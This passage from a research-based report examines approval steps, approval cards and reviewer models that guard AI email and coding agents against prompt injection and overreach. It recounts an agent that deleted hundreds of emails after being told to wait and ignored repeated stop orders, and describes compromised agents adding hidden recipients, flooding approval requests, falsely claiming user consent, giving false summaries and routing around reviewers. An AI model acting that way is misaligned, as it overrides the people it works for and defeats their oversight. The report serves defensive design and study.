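Finally, the gateway runs the call it stored. If the agent submits different settings with the same reference number, nothing runs. OpenClaw also runs a stored version of the command and rejects later changes. In Kodathala and colleagues' system, each approval expires and works only once, so the agent cannot use it to send the message again. The gateway's work takes a few milliseconds, so nearly all the time spent on the step is the user's.

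### Why telling the agent to ask is not enough

Users often try to get the same protection by telling the agent to check with them before it acts. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, did this with OpenClaw in February 2026. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent instead began deleting mail in bulk. She ordered it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. It had deleted hundreds of emails by the time she shut it down, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

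The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue thought her real inbox was too large for the model's context, so the program replaced the earlier conversation with a summary (a process called compaction) that left out her instruction. She was not sure this was the full explanation. She had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

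An experiment modelled on the incident makes her explanation plausible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b tools to list, read and delete mail. They told it to suggest deletions but not to act until the user said so. When the context exceeded 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the program compacted it, and the researchers sent a message such as "continue" that authorised no deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted mail before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30.

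The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. Even when the researchers repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 sessions.

More capable models also lose such instructions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied compaction with frontier models from early 2026 in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. In real coding sessions, instructions about how to work and what not to do were dropped from summaries about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can often recover its task from the files it is working on, whereas a restriction may exist only in the conversation. Similarly, an email agent can still infer from a full inbox that there is sorting to do,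 but it can't infer from the inbox that it should wait.

Wang and colleagues reduced the loss by having a small model copy the user's restrictions into a separate list, which the program added after each compaction. On questions with one compliant and one non-compliant answer, this raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. A failure rate of around one in 20 may be acceptable for a preference about tone, but it is far too high for deleting mail. A hostile email can also still cause the model to ignore a retained instruction.

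An approval step in code does not depend on what the model remembers. Yue's screenshot shows her agent deleting the mail by running commands on her computer, the kind of action OpenClaw's approval step can hold, but as of May 2026, OpenClaw ran such commands without asking by default. Her orders to stop were apparently only messages to the model, and she needed a control that would halt the program around it. Afterwards, the agent told her that it had saved her rule to its memory as a hard rule, which is also only text for the model to read.

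### How well confirmation suits email

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider user confirmation more practical for an email assistant than for an agent that runs computer commands or writes code. Most people can check an email and its recipients, but many could not tell what a command would do.

They expect the burden to be fairly light on a desktop, because the user has asked for the action and will be willing to review it. It could be much heavier through a voice interface on a phone or smartwatch, where the user has to hear all of a long reply in order and remember it, and can't skim it or look back at the address as they could on a screen.

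The verdict on desktop assistants fits an assistant that carries out one request at a time. An email-triage agent often acts on messages the user has not read, under a general request such as "answer anything routine". The user has no reply in mind to compare with the one on the card, and first has to find out what the sender wanted. Approving a triage agent's replies is therefore probably more work than Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest. Including the original message on the card would help.

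They think a sufficiently vigilant user would stop many attacks, including mail to the wrong recipient and mail whose text an attacker has manipulated. Confirmation gives little protection against private data hidden in the message's text, for example in invisible characters, because even a careful user could approve a message that looks normal.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reject exempting mail to coworkers from confirmation, because an attacker could still impersonate the user. When discussing another defence, they add that a manipulated message to a coworker could contain a further prompt injection, which might then affect the coworker's agent.

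### What the card must show

Reading the approval card carefully helps only if the card is accurate. In Kodathala and colleagues' main example, the user asks the agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent blind-copies an address the attacker controls. If the agent also writes the card, it can name the boss, the file and the subject correctly but leave out the extra recipient. The user then sees what they asked for and has no reason to refuse.

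When the gateway writes the card, it puts both addresses in the title and the number of recipients in a warning line. It shows the agent's explanation only in a box marked as untrusted, and it flags anyone the user has not written to before. It also keeps names chosen by the agent apart from the card's own labels, so the agent cannot imitate those labels.

The gateway also replaces invisible characters with visible markers and warns the user about them. This addresses part of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' concern about hidden data, because code can find characters that readers cannot see. It would not reveal a secret that an attacker had hidden in the wording of an ordinary sentence.

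Before a bulk action, the gateway should search for the matching messages, show how many it found, and let the user open the list. Once the user approves, it should delete only those messages. One of the commands in Yue's screenshot, for example, was to trash everything in the inbox older than 15 February that was not on a list of mail to keep. If the approval card showed only this rule, the user would not know which messages it covered, and the set of matching messages could change before the command ran.

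Kodathala and colleagues tested the card on 609 task pairs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. Each pair contained an ordinary user task and an attacker's task. The agent requested the attacker's action while claiming to carry out the user's task, and a simulated approver compared the description it saw with the user's task. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the card and 3% of the time when trusted code wrote it. The attacks that still succeeded with trusted code all used actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

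This approver never overlooked anything on the card, so its result is a best case. Another simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. Attacks on that approver succeeded at a rate of 0.54 with or without the trusted card. Removing the explanation reduced the rate to 0.05. An "untrusted" label therefore does not help someone who reads only the text beneath it. A mail agent's card could reasonably hide the explanation until the user asks for it.

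Attacks also succeeded more often when the card left out details. In a test with an approver that sometimes missed differences, 20% of attacks succeeded when the card showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% for the full card. The shorter card left out an injected email's subject, body and any extra recipients.

Kodathala and colleagues then tested 15 current language models from nine vendors as approvers, a role that models already fill in some deployed agents. The models judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. In the email example, all 15 approved the action when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the trusted card. Across all the attacks, the catch rate rose from 30% with the description to 98% with the card. With the card, the models did worst, at 88%, on attacks that openly replaced a detail of the request, because some accepted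 a plausible-looking replacement.

The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, but none when they saw the agent's description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. Many message bodies contained placeholder text, which only the card displayed, and the models gave this as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%. A real card could cause the same problem if it showed a message as raw code or cut it off.

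The rule from the previous section can be used to estimate how much a better card could help, keeping the other example values unchanged. With the agent's description, the models' results correspond to *d* = 0.30 and *f* = 0, and asking is the best option when a mistake would lose the user between about 22 and 200 minutes. With the trusted card, *d* is 0.98 and *f* is 0.16, and the range becomes about 31 to 5,800 minutes. The agent could then help with much riskier tasks if the user checked the card as well as the models did.

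There is no evidence yet that users would use the card. Kodathala and colleagues had no human participants and chose the simulated approvers' error rates themselves. Their experiments show how much a card can help an approver who uses it, but not how real users decide.

### Approving one exact message

An accurate approval card doesn't protect the user if the agent can change the email after the user approves it. European payment rules address the same problem by linking a customer's approval code to the amount and the payee, so that the code stops working if either changes. An email approval should cover every recipient, the subject, the full text and the attachments. If the agent revises an approved draft because another message has arrived in the thread, it should ask for approval again.

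Kodathala and colleagues tested four attacks that happen after approval, including changing the action and reusing an old approval. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session, and none succeeded against their full system. Any change invalidates the approval, so the gateway does not have to check whether the change is harmful.

Many developers do not get this protection by default. Kodathala and colleagues examined the approval features of ten popular software packages for building or running agents. For eight of these features, they could measure whether an approval was tied to an exact action. Three passed and one passed in part, but the other four let someone change the action after the user had approved it. Developers who know about these gaps can close some of them.

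Exact approval is harder to combine with an "allow similar" button. In Kodathala and colleagues' system, the permission this button grants fixes every recipient but can allow any amount up to a limit and any text up to a certain length. It also expires and has a maximum number of uses. The option reduced one attack's success rate from 0.20 to 0 when the approver sometimes missed a changed recipient, but raised it from 0.30 to 0.70 when the approver was careless, because one careless click also approved later messages.

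In a mail agent, the main weakness of a standing permission is the free text. If the user allows all status reports to a colleague, an attacker cannot add a recipient but may still be able to write the message, which is enough to impersonate the user. A standing permission should therefore also specify most of the text in advance, for instance with a template for acknowledgements.

Using a separate phone made no measurable difference in these experiments. A trusted window on the agent's own computer gave the same result in 137 of 140 scenario tests, and the other three differed only because the window lacked the "allow similar" option. But none of the tests let the attacker control the computer's display, and protecting against that is the main reason to use a phone. The phone is therefore most useful for agents like Yue's, which can run commands on the machine that would show the card. It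 also provides a signed record that someone else can check later.

### When the agent keeps asking

A compromised agent can send request after request until the user allows one. In Kodathala and colleagues' test, the agent made up to 30 different harmful requests in a session, and without limits at least one always got through. Their system allowed only one open request at a time, restricted the number of calls per minute and locked the agent out after three denials. With these limits, flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

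Locking an agent out after repeated denials gives only limited protection. If a user wrongly allows one harmful request in five and the agent is locked out at the third denial, the chance that at least one harmful request gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A stricter lockout would lower this chance, but it would also shut down an honest agent after a few ordinary mistakes. For a mail agent, it may be better to lock out only the kind of action the user denied, so that denying a forward does not stop the agent from labeling newsletters.

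The limits also have to apply across sessions. The flooding test took place within a single session, but an attacker can send another email the next day. If each message starts a new session and resets the limits, the attacker can keep trying indefinitely.

### What no approval step covers

An approval step can stop only the actions that pass through it. If a hostile email makes the agent give the user a false summary, the step has no action to hold. Producing a false summary was the attacker's most successful goal in Wu and colleagues' test. The agent can also leave an important message out of the summary, and the user will have no reason to look for it.

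Actions that the policy allows without asking, which may include archiving a security warning, are equally exposed. One attack by Kodathala and colleagues got past every approval design because the agent falsely claimed that the user had requested the action, and the policy accepted the claim. The separate authorisation record described in the previous section would guard against this.

The user may also approve a harmful action that the card describes correctly. In the invoice fraud of October 2026, an accurate card would have shown that the agent was forwarding an email with an invoice attached to the company's own payments staff. To stop the fraud, the controller would have needed to doubt the invoice, and the card could have helped only by making the attachment and the original sender easy to inspect.

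A false summary can undermine an approval in the same way. Suppose the agent tells the user that a supplier needs a copy of a contract, when the email actually came from a stranger. The card accurately shows the recipient and attachment, and the user approves because they believe the summary. A link to the original email, displayed by the mail program and not by the agent, would let the user check, but a user who opened it every time would be reading the mail the agent was supposed to read for them.

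## How well people judge approval requests

Even when an approval card describes an action accurately, the outcome depends on the judgment of the person reading it. In experiments published in 2026, people refused between one in seven and three in four of the requests they should have refused. The lowest rate came from the experiment closest to daily use, in which one dangerous request was hidden among ordinary ones.

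### A simulated day with an assistant

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant handled the inbox and calendar in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon, and the remaining travel plans in the evening. Of its 18 scripted actions, 11 were part of what the participant had asked for, such as answering a dinner invitation or moving a promotional email to the trash. The other 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Everyone saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, including the recipient, amount or data involved, but nothing marked an action as overreach.

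One group of 34 participants allowed or denied every action. For a second group of 44, a reviewer model had judged the actions in advance. It let eight run and passed ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The remaining 35 participants first set separate standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule could be "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never". Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox, fell under none of the rules and ran automatically.

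| | Approval of every action | Reviewer model passes on doubtful actions | Four standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Share of overreach requests that users allowed | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who had to review every action approved two in five cases of overreach, although overreach made up more than a third of the actions they saw. They also denied about 6% of the actions they had asked for, and took about eight seconds to answer each request. The worked example for the cost rule uses this group's values of *d*, *f* and *c*.

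The reviewer model reduced the number of requests its group had to judge by almost half. That group blocked slightly less overreach, but the difference of six percentage points could be due to chance because the groups were small. The model had sent every case of overreach to the users, so the users themselves allowed all of the overreach that went ahead.

The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the reviewer model, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

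The rules did not clearly save time either. Participants spent about 31 seconds setting them and 98 seconds answering requests. If they kept their rules and behaved the same way on a second day, they would save about 44 seconds compared with approving everything, but about 1.4 more unrequested actions would go through.

### Why the standing rules protected less

Participants seldom used the rules to decide in advance what the agent could do. Of the 140 rules they set, 114 were "ask me first", 16 were "never" and 10 were "do it automatically". As a result, 199 of the group's 245 cases of overreach led to approval requests, and participants allowed 133 of them. Only 15 ran automatically, so participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

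Nothing the participants had asked for that day required private information, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked only overreach. Ten of the 35 chose "never" and 23 chose "ask me first", which was reasonable because they could not know in advance whether they might need the assistant to look something up. The other three categories each contained both requested actions and overreach, so no single rule suited every action in a category. Participants' "never" rules in those categories blocked 11 actions they had asked for.

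This explains why the rules blocked little by themselves, but not why participants allowed two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about, when the other groups allowed less than half. One possible reason is that the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so received fewer requests. That can account for only part of the difference, because even counting the cases that the rules settled, 60% of overreach ran in this group, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve every action.

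Fatigue does not explain this result well either, because the group with rules answered fewer requests than the group without them. Perhaps people who had set a rule relaxed because they took each request as a sign that the rule was working. Yan did not collect participants' reasons, so this is a guess.

People were also less strict about specific proposals than about the general idea. Before the simulated day, participants had said which kinds of action the assistant should never take. Under their own rules, they later received 56 requests for overreach of these kinds and allowed 24. Unlike the abstract question, a specific request can include a purpose, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

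Participants in all three groups reported similar, high levels of control. A developer therefore cannot use people's sense of control to judge whether an approval design protects them. When people choose "ask me first", Yan suggests showing them which actions would need their approval and how often. After repeated approvals, the program could also propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient.

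The experiment has several limits. The actions were scripted, and no participant's own money or mail was at stake. There was no attacker, so every description was honest and none was written to make overreach look routine. A session of about 11 minutes cannot show what happens after months of use.

The program also assigned people to groups at random only at first, and later put all new recruits in the group with rules, which had fewer people. This probably did not produce the result, because among the 94 participants who joined before the change, the 16 with rules still blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than those asked to approve every action.

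A more basic problem is that people don't always mind overreach. In the group that had to review every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport and confirm the flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but some of them were presumably glad of it. If this call is excluded, the group blocked 68% of overreach instead of 60%, so people may catch somewhat more than 60% of the actions they don't want.

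### What the request shows

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests a case in which even an accurate approval card can fail to reveal a problem. A user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then requests approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

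The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four approval screens, 20 to each. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, from email, document and purchasing tasks, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests allowed | Legitimate requests allowed | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact settings of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
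| The settings, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The fourth screen showed the user's original restriction at the top and, directly above the buttons, a notice that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and was about to go to the auditor. No label identified this as a violation, so the volunteers had to work that out themselves.

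Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Arranging them around the consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the plain log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, volunteers allowed 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

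The fuller screens also took about twice as long as the short description, and people who used them refused more legitimate requests. If the other example values in the cost rule stayed the same, replacing the short description with the fourth screen would raise the largest loss at which asking makes sense from about 220 minutes to about 408, and would slightly raise the smallest. The extra detail is therefore worth showing before the agent sends a contract, but not before it archives a newsletter.

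These percentages probably overstate how well the volunteers would judge requests in their own mailboxes. People who see an unsafe request half the time soon learn to expect one, but the owner of a real mailbox might go weeks without seeing any. The volunteers were unpaid, the groups were small, and Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory.

### Approval in daily use

The best figures on real use come from coding agents, which ask before they run commands or change files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (early 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of its requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% by August.

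A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If 97 of 100 commands are fine, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. Some of those rejections must have been matters of taste, since a safe plan may not be what the user wants, but they show that people will reject a request when they have something substantial to judge.

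Many users turn off approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff who used its coding agent, Codex, allowed every command beginning with "python", which is enough to run almost any program. The equivalent in an email agent would be one click that lets it send all future emails without asking.

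In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that had damaged or leaked files or had flaws that would let them do so. Shortcomings in user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, typically through a setting that users call "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information, for instance by naming a script without showing what it would do. Six reports involved both problems.

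In most of these 105 cases, the user never judged the harmful action. The reports cannot show how often users catch dangerous requests, because people rarely complain publicly about a request they refused. But they suggest that a developer whose agent asks for approval too often may end up with no approval step. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the files, 40% involved some permanent loss.

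Users who switch off approval requests may still be paying attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer steps individually but interrupted the agent more often. This is a sensible way to supervise coding, because a developer can usually restore an earlier version. It suits email less well, because the message has already been sent by the time the user objects.

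### How attention declines with repetition

Approval fatigue is older than AI agents. Hossain and colleagues recount research from the early 2010s which found that few phone users noticed or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. People accepted familiar-looking consent dialogs without much thought, and the effect of browser warnings depended strongly on their design.

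The largest recent test is Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked with a coding agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

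Fatigue could explain this, but so could differences between the testers, since each saw only one dangerous command. Those who click fastest may also be the ones who reach 50 requests. The 17% is more striking, because it means that five in six testers missed the command before they had much time to tire. Some may already have had the habit of clicking "allow", and others may not have understood the command or cared what happened in a test environment.

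Anthropic published the result to support replacing most manual approvals with a reviewer model, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. An email is also easier to judge than a shell command. Still, with a catch rate near 14% and the other example values unchanged, asking would be the best option only when the user would lose about 113 to 152 minutes to a mistake.

People describe their own behaviour more favourably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approval defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to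 click something".

No one has yet established how many approval requests a day are too many, so developers of email agents have no tested limit to aim for. In a simulation reported in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) found that extra requests improved oversight up to a point and then made it worse. Turan names a study with real reviewers as the obvious next step.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares several ways that existing agents reduce the number of approval requests. Some agents ask only when an action would leave a restricted environment. Others offer an "always allow" button for the rest of a session.

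An agent can also ask users to approve a whole plan. A mail agent might present one list each morning, with 40 newsletters to archive and three replies to send. The high rejection rate for coding plans suggests that users would consider such a list more carefully than 43 separate requests, but they could also miss a bad item in a long list.

### When the agent works against the user

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied what people notice when an attacker controls their agent. The researchers gave 303 participants realistic tasks with deliberately compromised agents, then asked whether anything had seemed unusual. In the email task, the participant worked through an inbox while the agent sent a reply containing private information and deleted the evidence.

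Across nine tasks, people noticed something in 8.6% of cases when they had seen only a general notice at the start. A reminder beside every response raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious raised it to 25.0%. The alert helped much less with email, where the rate rose from 9.3% to 15%, than in a web-search task, where it rose from 9.8% to 50%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking, since working out whether an email is authentic takes longer than looking at a search result.

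Technical experience did not help. With only the general notice, participants with advanced technical skills noticed 6.8% of attacks, and the others noticed 9.6%. Some people who missed the attack said the warnings made them trust the system more, because they saw the warnings as a sign of good safeguards. A mail agent that fills its screen with security notices could have the same effect.

These percentages do not measure how often people catch attacks in approval requests, because participants did not have to approve the hidden reply. An approval step would have shown it to them. The result is most relevant to false summaries and other attacks that an approval step does not cover. The paper also gives two different sets of sizes for the three warning groups, which makes the comparison between warnings less certain than it appears.

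### Stakes, rarity and a working estimate

People often say they pay the most attention when the most is at stake. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents reported checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests.

People's actions are less consistent. In the group that had to approve or reject every action in Yan's experiment, 21% allowed the assistant to announce their travels publicly, by far the lowest rate. But exactly 12 of the 34 participants allowed each of four very different actions: buying $12 of travel insurance, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading bank transactions and reading private messages. Participants in Li and colleagues' study rated a medical task as the most serious of the nine, yet noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. Both experiments used invented data, and people may be more careful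 with their own, but developers should not assume so. They should make serious requests look different from routine ones.

The rarity of unsafe requests may affect how often people catch them more than the stakes do. People caught 45% to 76% of unsafe requests when half of all requests were unsafe, about 60% when seven in 18 were overreach, and 14% when a session contained only one dangerous command. The tasks and participants also differed, so the pattern cannot be attributed to rarity alone. But we would expect it if people adjust their attention to how often they find something wrong. Unsafe requests in a real mailbox will usually be rarer than in any of these experiments.

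If a mail agent seldom asks for approval and shows the full message, a reasonable guess is that users will catch 60% of ordinary overreach. Developers should plan for a rate closer to 15% when a rare hostile request appears among many routine ones. Better wording and more information can raise the rate, but the evidence for this comes from people who were constantly seeing unsafe requests.

Developers can measure how well users judge approval requests instead of guessing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the user catches them. An email agent could occasionally ask for approval to forward a message to an unknown address, and the program would discard the action whatever the user answered. If users approve most of these requests, the approval step gives them little protection. The tests would have to be infrequent,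 because each one takes up some of the attention it measures, and users should agree to them in advance. The tests might also make users more careful. In the two groups given stronger warnings in the study by Li and colleagues, over 90% of the people who noticed an attack said they would be more careful afterwards.

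## Letting a second model decide when to ask

Users may catch only about one in seven rare hostile requests, so a developer has good reason to have something else check the agent's actions first. One option is a reviewer model, a second language model that receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action and returns "allow", "block" or "ask". Only "ask" sends the user an approval request. Yan tested this arrangement with one group of participants.

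The reviewer runs at the same point as an approval step, in the code between the agent and the mail service. The main design choice is whether to also give it untrusted content, such as the email that prompted the action. A reviewer that sees the email can check whether a reply makes sense, but a hostile email can then mislead both the agent and the reviewer. Withholding the email makes the reviewer harder to attack but gives it less information for judging the action.

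### Three actions in one mailbox

Suppose the user tells the agent to "sort my new mail and answer anything routine". The agent proposes to archive a newsletter, reply to a colleague, and forward a contract to an address the user has never written to.

The reviewer should allow the agent to archive a newsletter, because this fits the request and the user can undo it. But the tool call may identify the message only by a number, and from that alone the reviewer cannot distinguish a newsletter from a warning that someone has changed the user's password. The program can look up the sender and add it to the reviewer's input.

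For the reply, the reviewer can check that the user has written to this address before and that the text contains no passwords or bank details. But if the reply says the user will speak on Thursday, the reviewer cannot find out whether the user still wants to.

Sending the contract should trigger an approval request because the recipient is new, the attachment is confidential, and nobody can take the message back. Blocking the action outright could also be a mistake, since the user may have hired a new lawyer by phone that morning.

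### Claude Code's auto mode

The best-documented reviewer is in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic described it in March 2026 under the name auto mode and made it the default for most individual and team plans in August.

The agent can read data without review. It can also edit files in the user's project without review, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to the reviewer, which first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons through the same information and decides again. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reviewer's reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user.

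The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might persuade the reviewer to allow something harmful, and the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain a prompt injection. When the company put both back, the reviewer caught less overreach. When it instead removed the user's messages along with the explanations and results, the reviewer missed less overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

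In Anthropic's first tests, the reviewer needlessly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. With so few real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The quick first pass alone would have missed 6.6% of the real cases, but it stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions.

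In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Given the same dangerous commands, the reviewer blocked 89% and Anthropic's paid testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also reports that the testers caught six of the 116 commands the reviewer missed. Asking the testers to check everything the reviewer had allowed would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught by less than one percentage point.

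The evidence on prompt injection is harder to interpret. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to attack Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But the average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%, so the reviewer had almost nothing to prevent. The attackers had also refined their messages against an older Claude model, and a new attack written for the current one might do better. The results for OpenAI's Codex are better evidence of what a reviewer adds, because the success rate of attacks on it fell from 19.03% to 5.83% when its own reviewer was on. Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, wants more independent confirmation before he accepts that Anthropic has solved the problem.

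Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried to defeat the reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

### When the request is ambiguous

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that don't make clear what the agent is allowed to do. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 tasks in which an agent must delete old files or code branches, cancel computing jobs, or restart services. A user might ask the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" for a range of tickets when some of the matching jobs belong to someone else.

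The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 81.0% of the unauthorised ones went ahead, partly because 93 of the actions were file edits, which the reviewer does not check. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored item, it often edited the file that listed the items. A mail agent could similarly get around a reviewer that checked forwards but not new filters.

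The reviewer also did badly on the 160 actions it did check. It missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions and needlessly stopped 31.9% of the authorised ones. It therefore blocked about three in ten of each kind, so its decisions did not distinguish between them. Ji and colleagues built the tasks to be difficult and tested one model with one run per task, so these figures do not estimate error rates in everyday use.

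Unstated rules explain most of the failures. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on a third agent, Qwen Code. The agents' reviewers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the unauthorised actions, respectively. But 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the benchmark might allow the agent to delete only the user's own files, even though the user had never mentioned that limit.

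Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating the limits, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. The reviewers missed between 8% and 26% of unauthorised actions, down from between 67% and 92%. The rate of needless stops also fell, from between 10% and 42% to 2% or 3%.

Stronger reviewer models did not have this effect. Two missed at least as many actions as the models they replaced. The third, Claude Opus 5.5, missed fewer only because it refused to answer the more detailed second check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Extra information about the files and jobs reduced misses only when the requests stated the limits. In that case, it cut the average miss rate from 9% to 1% across ten model set-ups.

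Stating the limits also helped the agents, which proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs when they repeated the tasks. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answers, so they were more complete than a real user's instructions would be. Still, an email user could get some of the benefit by replacing "answer anything routine" with "reply only to people I have written to before, and don't agree to dates or payments".

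The cost rule shows how much this matters. Here, *d* and *f* describe the reviewer's decisions instead of the user's, the review takes none of the user's time, and the other example values stay the same. The last column compares the reviewer with acting unchecked, asking the user every time, and leaving the task to the user.

| Conditions | Unwanted actions missed | Wanted actions stopped | Reviewer is the best option if a mistake would lose the user |
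|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding at Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% | About 1 to 860 minutes |
| AmPermBench, actions the reviewer checked | 70.3% | 31.9% | Never |
| Claude Code in Yang and colleagues' test, limits stated | 8% | 2% | About 3 to 1,800 minutes |

The same product can therefore be better than asking the user or worse than having no check, depending mostly on how clearly the user has said what is allowed.

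### How far the coding results apply to email

An email-triage agent usually works under a general request and may run for weeks on a single sentence of instruction, so its work is more like the tasks in AmPermBench than like ordinary coding. A programmer gives instructions throughout a session, and the reviewer can learn something about what the user wants from each one.

Harmful emails can also look more ordinary than harmful commands. Forwarding an invoice may be routine or fraudulent, whereas deleting a production database is dangerous whoever does it. In the October 2026 fraud, a reviewer that received only the user's request and the tool call would have seen an invoice going to the company's own payments staff, and would probably have allowed it. Ji and colleagues found some sign of this weakness in coding too. Auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named one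 target and 77.6% when it covered many, although differences between the tasks explain part of the gap.

Letting the agent try another approach after an action is blocked is also riskier in email. An agent blocked from forwarding a contract might paste its text into a reply. In one of Anthropic's own examples, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public site, and auto mode stopped it. For mail that leaves the user's account, it is usually better to ask the user than to block the action.

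Anthropic has been more cautious with email. In August 2026, 9to5Google reported that Claude asks the user by default before it sends, replies to or forwards email from Gmail. Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, but its published measurements cover only Claude Code.

### Detectors and reviewers against hostile email

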